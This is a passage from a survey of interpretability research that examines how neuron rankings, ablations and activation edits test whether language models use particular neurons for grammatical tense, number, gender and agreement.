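Antverg and Belinkov found that every ranking in its normal order beat the random order, and that shifting neurons from the bottom of a ranking did not affect the output at all. They take these results as a sign that the rankings are consistent. But the neurons at the bottom of the PROBELESS ranking have nearly the same average for every label, so the edit barely changes their values. That would explain the lack of effect even if the model relied heavily on those neurons for something else.

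GAUSSIAN has a further disadvantage, because it passes over near-copies of neurons it has already selected. Suppose 20 neurons all equal +1 in the past tense and −1 in the present, and the model chooses the past tense whenever their sum is positive. PROBELESS puts all 20 at the top, whereas GAUSSIAN selects only one. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every coefficient be 8. Shifting one neuron to the present takes it from +1 to

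1 + 8 × (−1 − 1) = −15.

After two of these shifts the sum is 18 − 30 = −12, so PROBELESS changes the tense with two neurons. Shifting GAUSSIAN's one copy brings the sum to 19 − 15 = 4, so the verb stays in the past tense. The model relies on all 20 neurons equally, including the one GAUSSIAN selected. GAUSSIAN can also select neurons whose values have the same average for each label and differ only in how widely they vary. The edit does not move these neurons.

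The distance the neurons are moved cannot fully explain the results. For English tense in layer 7 of XLM-R, PROBELESS reached its CLWV of 9% with 60 neurons and LINEAR reached 34% with 50. The PROBELESS neurons must have been moved further in total, yet far fewer verbs changed tense. The later layers evidently respond to some neurons much more than to others. Researchers could measure that response fairly by shifting the same number of neurons from each ranking by the same total distance.

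### Steering an output and being used for it

A more basic problem is that neurons may be able to change an output without normally influencing it. A set of neurons can steer tense if setting them to some values changes the tense of the model's words. The model normally uses them for tense only if the values they take on ordinary text affect the tense it produces. A strong edit tests whether the neurons can steer tense, but it can easily be mistaken for a test of whether the model normally uses them for it.

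A variant of the toy model shows the gap. Let neurons a and b both be +1 in past-tense contexts and −1 in present-tense ones, and let the model give "slept" a score of 2a + 0.2b and "sleeps" a score of 0. In a past-tense sentence, editing b alone has these effects:

| Edit | b | Score for "slept" | Probability of "slept" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| Zero b | 0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Shift b with coefficient 1 | −1 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
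| Shift b with coefficient 8 | −15 | −1.0 | 0.27 |

On ordinary text b never decides the tense, because its contribution of 0.2 cannot outweigh a's contribution of 2. The strong shift lets b decide the tense by giving it a value 15 times larger than any it normally takes. An experimenter who tried only the strong shift would therefore conclude that the model uses b to choose the tense, while one who only zeroed b would conclude that b does not matter. Neurons like b would produce the contrast found for Spanish gender, where CLWV was 37% after shifting and 0% after zeroing. Redundancy could also produce it, if the remaining neurons made up for the zeroed ones but could not outweigh a strong shift.

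In multilingual BERT, only the top-ranked neuron receives the full coefficient of 8, but others near the top may also move well past the target average. Antverg and Belinkov found that low strengths changed few labels, which suggests that values within the normal range were often not enough to change the word, although the lower-ranked neurons hardly move at low strengths.

In the Spanish gender example, however, most of the words changed by the strong edits had the right lemma but the wrong gender, which random damage would be unlikely to produce. Later layers must therefore respond to those neurons in a way related to gender. It is unclear how often that response determines a word in normal text. Researchers could test this by replacing the neurons' values with those from a real word of the other gender, which would keep each neuron within its usual range.

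Later work on generative models also uses values outside the normal range. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) edits Llama-3-8B through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a representation down into features. The paper sets a single feature for a grammatical concept to a multiple of the highest value observed in the data. Such an edit can show that the feature steers the output, but ordinary text never produces a value that high.

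### Controlling tense, number and gender in translation

Bau and colleagues had already tried to control grammar through individual neurons in their English–Spanish translation model. They matched each English word with its Spanish translation. They then measured how well the value of each neuron in the encoder's top layer on the English word predicted the tense, number or gender of the Spanish word. Finally, they set the most predictive neurons to a new value for that English word and had the decoder generate a new translation.

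The new value was a point on the line through the neuron's averages for the two labels. With μ(from) for the original label and μ(to) for the desired one, an edit that overshoots the target is

μ(to) + β × (μ(to) − μ(from)).

The paper describes the two averages the other way round, so that a positive β would move the neuron away from the target. The labels are probably swapped. Unlike the mean-shift edit, which adds an amount to the neuron's existing value, this method sets the neuron to the same value for every word.

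An edit succeeded if the Spanish word matched with the English word had the desired label. With a single neuron, Bau and colleagues changed past to present in 67% of cases and present to past in 49%. The best rates for number and gender were 37% and 21%, each with five neurons, and adding more neurons did not help. Bau and colleagues suggest that number and gender are spread over more neurons than tense. At the best setting for tense, BLEU fell by about 2 points.

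The edit often removed the original tense without producing the new one. Of 1,225 past-tense verbs, 820 came out in the present, 85 stayed in the past, 9 matched words in both tenses, and 311 matched no tensed word. When the edit went from present to past, 1,363 of 3,235 verbs (42%) matched no tensed word. Bau and colleagues count these as partial successes. The same counts for unedited translations would show how many of the verbs had a tensed translation before the edit.

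Their definition of success is looser than CLWV because it allows the Spanish word's lemma to change. This matters most for gender. When they pushed "parties" in "The interested parties" towards the masculine, the feminine "partes" became "partidos", which usually means political parties. When they did the same to "Questions relating to information", "cuestiones" became "temas". In both cases, the gender changed because the model chose another noun. Antverg and Belinkov would not have counted either change as CLWV.

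The paper's examples also help to distinguish steering from normal use, although Bau and colleagues chose them by hand. To put "supported" into the present tense in "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", they set the tense neuron to +10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. The encoder could never produce these values itself, because every value in an LSTM's state lies between −1 and 1. But in the Spanish model, a value of 0 was enough to turn "apoyó" (supported) into "apoya" (supports), and a number neuron set to 0.125 turned "Las partes interesadas" into the singular "La parte interesada". Both values are within the normal range, so the Spanish examples are better evidence of use than the French or Chinese ones.

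In the number example, the edit applied only to the word "parties", but the article and the adjective changed along with the noun. Bau and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, which had learned to write grammatical Spanish. Changing one neuron can therefore change several words in a consistent way.

### Copying words that the model can see

Multilingual BERT had a different task from the translation model. Antverg and Belinkov did not mask any words, so when the model read "makes", it only had to output "makes" and did not need to work out the right tense from the context.

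This limits what both edits can show. Zeroing might do little because the model can recover the identity of a visible word from many other neurons, even if it would need the zeroed ones to fill in a blank. A successful shift might only make the representation of "makes" resemble that of "made", so that the model copies the wrong word. The edited neurons would then affect the tense of the output by changing which word the model copies. To test whether BERT uses tense to choose a verb, one would hide the verb in a sentence such as "Yesterday she [blank] to the station" and edit the representation at the blank.

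Experiments on more recent models suggest that a visible sentence makes steering harder. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered tense and aspect (such as whether an action is ongoing or completed) in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They estimated a direction (a combination of neurons) for each label, rather than ranking neurons, and added it to the residual stream as the model generated each word.

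When the models wrote their own sentences, steering produced a well-formed sentence in the desired tense in 94% of cases for Llama and 96% for Qwen. In two other tasks, the model had to repeat a sentence from the prompt or put it into another tense or aspect. The highest success rate for tense in these tasks was 73%, and the lowest for aspect was 18%. All these figures are for the most successful combination of layer, strength and method, so a setting chosen in advance would probably do worse.

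The method judged success with a probe that detected the tense of the finished sentence, so it could count a sentence as a success even if the topic had changed completely. One unsteered sentence described a sunset over the ocean, but steering Llama towards the present tense produced a sentence about a 25-year-old vegetarian. In the repetition task, the result also depended on where Klerings and colleagues intervened. Steering every piece of the verb in the prompt turned "It is snowing" into "It was snowing", but steering only the last piece changed nothing, and steering throughout the generated sentence produced "It was a day". Because the same direction worked in one place and failed in others, a single unsuccessful edit establishes little.

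### A later test of the mean-shift edit

Antverg, Ben-David and Belinkov (2022), in *IDANI*, used the mean-shift edit to help a model handle unfamiliar kinds of text. They trained BERT on one domain, such as airline reviews, and tested it on another, such as film reviews. They ranked the neurons in its last layer by how well each distinguished the two domains, then shifted the top-ranked neurons towards their averages in the training domain without changing the classifier on top.

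They compared LINEAR and PROBELESS on 52 pairs of domains, covering sentiment, logical inference and identifying the product features mentioned in reviews. With the best strength and number of neurons for each pair, PROBELESS outperformed LINEAR in 47 pairs, and its average gain was 1.77 points, compared with 0.93 for LINEAR. But choosing those settings required the correct answers to the test data. With β fixed at 8 and the number of neurons at 50, both rankings gained 0.25 points on average. PROBELESS improved results on 21 pairs and worsened them on 9, while LINEAR improved 23 and worsened 7.

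The results with the best settings also make changing neurons look safer than it is, because the search included the option of changing none. The best score could therefore never be lower than the original.

The 47 wins partly answer the objection about the size of the edit. Antverg and colleagues searched strengths from 1 to 10 separately for each ranking, so a larger β could make up for some of LINEAR's smaller movements. PROBELESS still did better, which suggests its neurons have some advantage beyond how far they move. However, a search over many settings also favors a ranking whose results vary more from one setting to the next. Domain is also not a linguistic property, so these results provide little evidence about grammar.

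### Part of speech in generative models

Part of speech was one of the 13 properties Antverg and Belinkov probed for, but not one of the three they edited. Their results therefore do not show whether a model uses the part-of-speech neurons that Dalvi and colleagues ranked. CLWV would be a poor measure for this property anyway, since changing a word's part of speech usually means replacing the word.

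Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, tested part of speech in Llama-3-8B. They gave the model the beginning of a sentence and had it predict the next word, which it could not copy. They kept only openings where the next word had the same part of speech in the original text and in all ten machine-written continuations.

"Neuron" here means one of the 14,336 units in a feed-forward layer. Saki Norouzi and colleagues selected them in three steps:

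1. For each sentence opening, use integrated gradients to estimate how much each unit contributes to the prediction, and keep the top 5% in every layer.
2. For nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs separately, keep the 100 units per layer that appear most often.
3. Discard units that appear about equally often, relative to the number of examples, for all four parts of speech.

This left 5,228 units, or 1.1% of the total. Disabling them changed the part of speech of the predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% for the same number of random units in each layer:

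| Units disabled | Verbs changed | Nouns changed | Adjectives changed | Adverbs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 46.3% | 22.3% | 59.2% | 37% |
| Random | 4.5% | 4.9% | 4.1% | 0.85% |

A classifier took as input which of 97 selected units in the last layer ranked among the top contributors to the model's prediction. From this, it could predict the next word's part of speech with 91% accuracy. These units therefore carry information about part of speech and also affect the output.

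The selection method makes that overlap likely, however, because its first step excluded units that encode part of speech without affecting the next word. A probe-based ranking might include many such units. The measure also counts any change of part of speech, including one caused by general damage. Random units are a weak control for such damage because most of them have little influence. A better control would be the units that passed the first two steps but failed the third, since they contribute strongly to predictions without favouring any part of speech.

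*GKnow* (2026), a study of gender in language models, ablated the highest-ranked neurons for gender in the model Olmo. Personal pronouns became less probable, while ablating random neurons had no statistically significant effect. A second ablation, which targeted only neurons associated with gender stereotypes, did not change the model's final predictions. The drop in pronoun probability does not by itself show that the model lost gender information. "He" and "she" could both become less likely while the preference between them stayed the same, so a test has to compare the two pronouns directly to isolate gender.

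## Tests on grammatical choices

A test that compares "he" directly with "she" doesn't measure anything else an ablation might have changed. The number-agreement task makes the same kind of comparison between verb forms. The experimenter gives the model the beginning of a sentence, such as "The boys near the car", and compares the probabilities of "greet" and "greets" as the next word. The model is right if it gives the correct form the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

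The noun between the subject and the verb makes the task hard. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will choose "greets", because "car" is singular. This rule gives the right answer whenever both nouns have the same number, so only sentences where the nouns differ in number can show whether the model has kept track of the subject.

Most studies that use this task rank neurons without a probe, by altering each one inside the model and measuring how much the choice changes. The top-ranked neurons therefore affect the choice by construction. This ranking doesn't show whether other neurons encode number without affecting the choice. The clearest evidence on that comes from a recurrent network.

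### Two units that carry number past another noun

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia. A unit here is a neuron in the usual sense. They zeroed each of the 1,300 units in turn and measured accuracy on several kinds of sentence. Only units 776 and 988 consistently brought accuracy to around chance on the hard sentences. A dash marks a loss of less than 10%:

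| Beginning of the sentence | Intact model | Unit 776 zeroed | Unit 988 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| The boy near the car | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boys openly and deliberately | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately | 98.7% | – | 82% |
| The boys probably | 99.6% | – | – |
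| The boy probably | 100% | – | – |

Unit 776 matters only when the subject is plural, and unit 988 only when it is singular. Neither matters when the verb follows the subject directly or after an adverb. The units can also matter without a second noun if enough words separate the subject from the verb, as the rows with "openly and deliberately" show.

These effects are too large to be explained by picking the worst results out of 1,300 ablations. Doing so would exaggerate small effects, but with 600 sentences in each condition, chance variation is only about 2 percentage points. Lakretz and colleagues also replicated their main findings in models trained from other random starting weights.

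On a test set drawn from real text, zeroing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but zeroing unit 988 made little difference. The model depends on unit 988 for sentences that start like "The boy near the cars", but a researcher with only that test set might have concluded that the model does not need the unit.

The network's internal gates help to explain the ablation results. An LSTM unit updates its stored value C at each word by the rule

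C(new) = f × C(old) + i × C(candidate),

where f (the forget gate) and i (the input gate) are between 0 and 1. To remember that "boy" is singular, a unit must let the information in at "boy" and then keep f near 1 and i near 0 until the verb. If it stores −1 at "boy", then at "cars" it computes 1 × (−1) + 0 × C(candidate) = −1, whatever the candidate is. The gates of units 776 and 988 behaved much like this, although the input gate stayed partly open for one word after the subject. Both units also have output weights that clearly separate singular verb forms from plural ones. The ablation, the gates and the weights therefore all point to the same function, which is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy alone.

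### Number information that follows the latest noun

Lakretz and colleagues then tested whether the rest of the network also encodes number. They trained a linear classifier on the activity of every unit except those two when the model reads the subject. They then applied the classifier to the activity at each later word, using only sentences whose two nouns differ in number.

They scored the classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen plural-subject sentence above a randomly chosen singular-subject one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. The score stayed fairly high until the second "the", then fell to zero around the second noun.

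A score of zero means that the classifier still detects a clear signal, but for the number of "cars" instead of "boy". The remaining units encode the number of the most recent noun. An ordinary probe for number, which labels each noun with its own number, would rate these units highly, even though in "The boy near the cars" they cannot supply the number the verb must agree with.

The same units are useful in easier sentences. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten such short-range units whose output weights also separate singular from plural verbs. Zeroing these ten, with or without units 776 and 988, lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than zeroing random sets of the same size. Whether a neuron's information about number helps the model thus depends on the sentence. Lakretz and colleagues also observed that units 776 and 988 almost always held the right number, even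 when the model chose the wrong verb. They suggested that the short-range units sometimes interfere, but left this for later study.

Training a new probe at the second noun could easily have hidden the difference. If the two nouns always differ in number, a probe can predict the subject's number perfectly by reading the number of "cars" and reversing it. To avoid this, the training sentences must include all four combinations of singular and plural.

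### A unit that follows the structure of the sentence

Units 776 and 988 have to store the subject's number until the verb, so something must control their gates. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that encode syntactic depth, which they measured as the number of phrases still open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth rises to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". Depth usually increases with a word's position in the sentence, so they sampled words so that depth and position were uncorrelated.

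A linear regression on the activity of all the units explained 85% of the variation in depth. Lakretz and colleagues called the units with unusually large weights "syntax units" and zeroed them together, which tests a probe-based ranking on a grammatical choice. Zeroing the syntax units lowered accuracy significantly compared with zeroing 1,000 random sets of the same size on four of the five sets of sentences they report, and the fifth result was just short of significance (p = 0.052). They give only p-values for this test, so the size of the loss cannot be compared with that for units 776 and 988.

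In the LSTM, units that a probe selects for depth matter to agreement, whereas removing the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy in the small bracket-matching transformers that Sharma and colleagues studied. But the LSTM units may matter because of something related to depth rather than depth itself, as the behaviour of unit 1150 suggests. Its activity rises from the subject to the main verb and drops immediately afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. That pattern looks more like a signal that the main verb is still to come than a count of open phrases.

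Unit 1150 also has exceptionally strong connections to the two number units. Its weights to their forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the mean of all incoming weights, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below it. While unit 1150 is active, it therefore helps both number units keep their stored values and block new ones. However, when Lakretz and colleagues zeroed 1,300 units one at a time, zeroing unit 1150 did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance. Other units may help to control the gates, or the gates may work well enough without unit 1150's signal.

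### The same test in twenty Italian models

English plural verbs have the same form as the infinitive, so that form is much more common than the singular. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, repeated the experiment in Italian, where the singular and plural forms are closer in frequency and adjectives also agree with their subjects in gender. They used an existing Italian LSTM of the same size and trained 19 more from different random starting weights. They ranked the units by how much damage zeroing each one alone caused, then zeroed the top unit, the top two, and so on up to ten.

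With a plural subject and a singular second noun, every model fell to chance after losing fewer than four units, with an average of two. The information is slightly more spread out than in the English model, but two units are still only about 0.15% of the network. In 19 of the 20 models, the gates of the most important units worked as they did in the English model. In seven of these, one unit stored both singular and plural, with positive values for one and negative for the other.

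Zeroing more units lowered accuracy on these sentences to below chance in every model. Without the number units, the models usually chose the singular verb. An average over all sentences could hide this default, because a model that always chose the singular would score 0% with plural subjects and 100% with singular ones, and the 50% average would look like guessing.

The results for gender were similar, except that there was no default gender. Zeroing three units reduced average accuracy to 56% and 52% in the two conditions where the nouns differed in gender.

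Lakretz and colleagues also predicted that the intact model would fail on some nested sentences because its mechanism for tracking grammatical number had so few units. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the model has to store the grammatical number of "boy" until "knows" and that of "farmer" until "watches". They expected that the mechanism could not store both and that the model would fail on the inner verb, "watches". In Italian sentences of this kind, the model scored below chance on the inner verb, while Italian speakers found it harder but stayed above chance. This result supports the account without relying on ablation, so damage from zeroing units cannot explain it.

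### Swapping in a value from another sentence

Zero may be a value that a neuron never takes on real text. An alternative is to give the neuron the value it would have had if the subject had been plural instead of singular. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, did this with causal mediation analysis, a method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate step. The procedure for one neuron is:

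1. Run "The doctor near the cars" and calculate y = P("observe") / P("observes"), the probability of the wrong form divided by that of the right one.
2. Run "The doctors near the cars" and record the neuron's value.
3. Run the first sentence again with the neuron set to the recorded value, and calculate the new ratio, y(neuron).

The neuron's indirect effect is

average of [y(neuron) / y − 1]

over many sentences and verbs. Changing the subject itself gives the total effect,

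average of [y(subject) / y − 1].

If y is 0.1 for the original sentence and 10 when the subject is plural, the total effect is 10 / 0.1 − 1 = 99. If swapping one neuron raises y to 0.12, its indirect effect is 0.2. Even an effect this small can matter, because effects on a ratio can multiply. If 25 neurons each raised y by 20% independently, together they would raise it about 95-fold, which is almost the whole 100-fold change. Averages of ratios are also sensitive to extreme cases. If 99 sentences have a total effect of 10 and one has 10,000, the average is about 110, so small differences between averages mean little.

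### Agreement neurons in transformers

Finlayson and colleagues tested five sizes of GPT-2, an early generative transformer, and two other transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet. They swapped one neuron at a time, using six sentence structures. When the verb directly followed the subject, GPT-2's total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000. The effects were close to zero in copies of the models with random weights.

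In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, which layers were important depended on whether anything separated the subject from the verb. When nothing did, the indirect effects of the top 5% of neurons kept rising towards the last layers, but with even one adverb in between, they peaked at the bottom of the network and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues infer that these models use two mechanisms, as in the LSTM. In XLNet, the pattern was the same for all structures.

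However, GPT-2's architecture could produce part of this contrast. The model predicts the verb from the position of the last word it has read. If that word is the subject, even the top layer at the subject's position can affect the prediction directly. If other words follow the subject, attention has to carry the information from the subject's position to a later one, which is impossible after the last layer. A single mechanism could therefore produce different layer patterns if the swaps took place at the subject.

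The effects were also more spread out in larger models, where the strongest effects in each layer were smaller. This suggests that in current models, which are much larger than GPT-2, zeroing one neuron at a time may miss neurons that matter as a group.

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) extended the method to French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They tested multilingual BERT, BERT-style models for single languages, and XGLM, a multilingual generative model. They masked the verb in the BERT-style models, so these models could not copy it, unlike in Antverg and Belinkov's experiment.

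They also checked whether the top neurons respond to grammar or just to words that often occur together. They ranked neurons by their effect on common English word pairs, such as "coaxial cable", and on plausible descriptions, such as a red apple. Almost none of the top 30 neurons for these tasks were among the top 30 for agreement. Different agreement structures, however, shared top neurons. This is hard to explain by chance, because two random sets of 30 have only about a 9% probability of sharing at least one neuron.

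### Sensitive neurons in a model with a weak preference

Mueller and colleagues then swapped neurons in groups, starting with those that had the largest indirect effects and adding about 1% of BERT's neurons at a time. In multilingual BERT, the total effect was often close to zero, so changing the subject's number hardly changed the model's preference. Yet swapping only the top-ranked neurons produced effects in the hundreds, up to about 340 for simple agreement. They conclude that many of the model's neurons are highly sensitive to agreement, but that a larger number weakly counteract them. In their view, tests of a model's output may underestimate its sensitivity to grammar.

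The maximum effect exceeds the total effect in any model where swapping some neurons raises y and swapping others lowers it. Suppose swapping each of ten neurons multiplies y by 1.5, and swapping each of ten others divides it by 1.5. Swapping all 20 leaves y unchanged, so the total effect is zero, but swapping only the first ten multiplies y by about 58.

This result is better evidence that the neurons can change the model's choice than that the model normally uses them to choose. Each neuron takes a natural value, but the combination is unnatural, because no real sentence makes the first ten neurons respond to "doctors" while the other ten respond to "doctor". On ordinary text, the opposing neurons also change and largely cancel the effect, so information about grammatical number reaches the output but has little influence on the final choice.

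### Ranking neurons by gradients

Measuring each neuron's effect requires a separate run for every neuron and sentence. Estimating the effects from gradients takes much less computation. A neuron's gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the neuron's value changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every neuron. If a neuron has value a and gradient g, zeroing it should lower the output by about a × g. The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the neuron's value.

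Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, used this estimate to rank neurons in GPT-2-XL. They gave each neuron the score

Σ a × ∂ log [P(expected) / P(other)] / ∂a,

summed over a set of example sentences. They then zeroed or doubled the top neurons and tested the model on new sentences. Their three tasks came from research on human language processing:

- **Sound and gender:** after an invented name, the model chooses between "he" and "she". People tend to treat names ending in a vowel, such as "Pelcra", as female.
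- **Implicit causality:** after "Gary scared Anna because", people usually continue with Gary, but after "Gary feared Anna because" they usually continue with Anna.
- **Sound and shape:** the model decides whether an invented word means something round or spiky. People tend to hear "bouba" as round and "kiki" as spiky.

The scores below are the average margin by which the model favours the answer people would expect, measured in logits, its raw scores before they become probabilities:

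| Task | Intact | Top 5 zeroed | Top 50 zeroed | Random 50 zeroed | Top 50 doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and gender | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 1.13 |
| Implicit causality | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 3.47 |
| Sound and shape | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.01 | −0.12 | −0.38 |

Zeroing 50 neurons almost eliminated the effects of implicit causality and of sound on gender, while zeroing random neurons barely changed them. The implicit causality result is more reliable, because the effect of sound on gender was only borderline significant in the intact model (p = 0.053), with 16 test items. The ranking already estimates the damage from zeroing each neuron, so the experiment mainly confirms that these estimates hold for new sentences.

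In the sound and shape task, none of the manipulations meaningfully improved or worsened performance. Duan and colleagues suggest that the model has no specialised neurons for this ability. But the intact model's margin of 0.13 was not significantly above zero, so there was no ability for an ablation to remove. The model might still encode the relevant sounds, but an ablation can't show that encoded information is unused if the intact model can't do the task.

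Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, tested how well such estimates match real interventions. Using prompts about facts, such as the capital of Japan, they shifted the activation of each tested feed-forward unit in small steps and recorded the probability of the correct answer. For shifts of up to 2 in either direction, the probability changed almost linearly with the activation for over 90% of units in six of the seven models, and for 65% in Qwen2.5-7B.

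Their method, NeurGrad, estimates the slope of this line by multiplying the gradient by the sign of the unit's activation. In Llama2-7B, its estimates correlated at 0.81 with the measured slopes, compared with 0.54 for integrated gradients, which Saki Norouzi and colleagues used to select part-of-speech units. NeurGrad took 0.16 seconds on average, and integrated gradients took 19 seconds. Zhao and colleagues did not run these interventions on grammatical choices, so the accuracy of its estimates for those choices is uncertain.

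Gradients of a probability have another weakness when researchers average them over sentences. Suppose neuron a has the value +1, the correct verb form scores 2a, and the other form scores 0. The correct form then has a probability of 0.88, and the gradient of that probability with respect to a is 0.21. If the correct form scores 10a instead, its probability is 0.99995 and the gradient is only 0.0005. Zeroing a lowers the probability to 0.5 in both cases, so the drop is larger in the second case even though the gradient is smaller. A neuron that matters mostly in sentences where the model is confident can therefore rank too low. Duan and colleagues avoid this problem by using the logarithm of the ratio of the two forms' probabilities, whose gradients are 2 and 10.

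### Units selected by their response to grammatical errors

Some recent studies rank units by their activity but test them by ablating them and measuring the effect on the model's choices. Their ranking method comes from neuroscience, where a "localizer" finds the brain's language areas by comparing responses to sentences with responses to lists of non-words. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, 2024) applied this comparison to large language models. Ablating the units that best distinguished sentences from non-words impaired performance on language tasks more than ablating the same number of other units. But sentences and non-words differ in vocabulary and meaning as well as grammar, so these units may not be specific to any grammatical property.

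In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven generative models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on BLiMP's minimal pairs, which cover 67 grammatical phenomena. They ranked units by how much the units' responses differed between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences at the last token, as the minimal-pair separability score does. For each phenomenon, they used half of the pairs to select the top 1% of units and zeroed those units. They then used the other half to measure how often the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

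Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. Two models account for much of the difference:

| Model | Average loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.72 |
| Phi-4-mini | 5.54 |
| Falcon3-3B | 5.28 |
| GPT2-XL | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.92 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 0.76 |

The average loss for the other five models was 3.9 points. In DeepSeek, the effects were inconsistent across phenomena, and the average loss was smaller than the overall average from ablating random units. The units a model uses for grammar are therefore not always among those that respond most strongly to errors.

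The timing of the units' responses may be one reason. A generative model scores a sentence by predicting each word from the words before it. Activity at the last token comes after all these predictions, so it cannot affect the score. Ablating the units can therefore lower accuracy only by changing their values at earlier words. A unit that responds to an error after it occurs could rank highly without helping the model avoid it.

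The ranking was also highly reproducible. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units separately from two halves of the data, the lists shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. But ablating the units did not cause significantly larger losses for phenomena with more consistent lists. As with the weight-based rankings that Eswar and colleagues tested, a stable list may not identify the neurons that the model uses.

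Kryvosheieva and colleagues' main claim is that different kinds of agreement share units. For example, the units selected for subject-verb agreement overlap with those selected for determiner-noun agreement, as in "these cats". *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) objects that this approach does not verify the units' direct causal impact. The ablations did lower accuracy, so this objection is too strong for the units as a whole. It is a fair criticism of the claim about sharing, though, because the shared units might not be the ones responsible for the loss. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also call for further interventions on the shared units.

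### How the two kinds of list compare

Zhao and colleagues compared how well two sets of neurons predicted the answers to multiple-choice tasks. One set was selected by activations and the other by estimated effects on the output. Only one task in this comparison, recognising names in text, concerned language structure. On that task, the neurons selected by activations did better in Llama3.2-3B (63.3% to 61.8%), those selected by estimated effects did better in Llama2-7B (49.8% to 45.3%) and Llama3.1-8B (83.3% to 82.6%), and the two sets tied in Qwen2.5-7B. On sorting news by topic, the neurons selected by activations did better in all four models.

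This comparison measures how well each set predicts the right answer, not how much removing the set harms the model's performance. In Llama2-7B, even sets of 64 units from the bottom of the effect-based ranking predicted answers better than chance, which again shows redundancy. It also shows that a classifier can extract useful information from effects as well as from activations. A ranking trained on estimated effects may therefore, like an ordinary probe, find patterns that the model's output does not reflect.

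Two studies of multilingual BERT allow an indirect comparison between neurons that encode number and neurons that affect agreement. The neurons that Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues' probe selected for number overlapped significantly in 40% of language pairs. When Mueller and colleagues selected neurons by their effect on agreement, most overlaps between languages were not significant. One explanation is that the model encodes number in some of the same neurons across languages but uses different ones to choose the verb. However, the probe ranked neurons in the last layer by how well they encoded each word's own number, while Mueller and colleagues tested every layer and changed the subject's number. The LSTM results show that the second difference can matter a lot, because the units that encode the latest noun's number were largely separate from those that carry the subject's number to the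 verb.

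## Why zeroing neurons can give the wrong answer

Zeroing neurons can make a model seem to rely on them less or more than it does. The output may stay the same even though the model uses the neurons, because other parts of the model make up for the loss. The output may also change even though the model hardly uses the neurons for the property being tested, because the zeros disrupt later layers.

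### Two neurons that share the work

In the toy model introduced at the start, the model took tense from neuron a and ignored neuron b. Suppose it adds them instead, so that "slept" scores a + b and "sleeps" scores 0. Both neurons are still +1 in past-tense contexts and −1 in present-tense ones. In a past-tense sentence, zeroing has these effects:

| Neurons zeroed | Score for "slept" | Probability of "slept" | Model's choice |
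|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.88 | slept |
| a | 1 | 0.73 | slept |
| b | 1 | 0.73 | slept |
| a and b | 0 | 0.50 | undecided |

Zeroing neurons a and b together removes the model's preference entirely, so the model uses at least one of them. But an experimenter who zeroes one neuron at a time and counts changed words will find no effect from either, and could wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. Leavitt and Morcos raise this objection to single-unit ablation in general.

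The error is partly due to the choice of measure. Zeroing either neuron halves the score, so an experimenter who recorded probabilities would have noticed the effect. With more copies, even the probabilities hardly change. If 20 neurons each contribute 0.1 to the score, zeroing one lowers the probability of "slept" from 0.88 to 0.87, and the model still prefers "slept" after 19 are zeroed. Redundancy on this scale could explain why Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 neurons in a layer without changing more words. But such redundancy is not universal, since zeroing unit 776 or unit 988 alone disrupted agreement in the English LSTM.

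### Later layers that compensate

In the a + b model, b contributes the same amount whether or not a is present, but in self-repair, a later part of the network changes its contribution in response to the ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an output y = x + f, where x normally equals u. The backup f is 0 when x equals u, and u when it does not. Setting x to 0 therefore leaves y at u, so the score doesn't change even though the model was using x.

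They looked for this behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they first calculated its direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt and measured how far the score fell.

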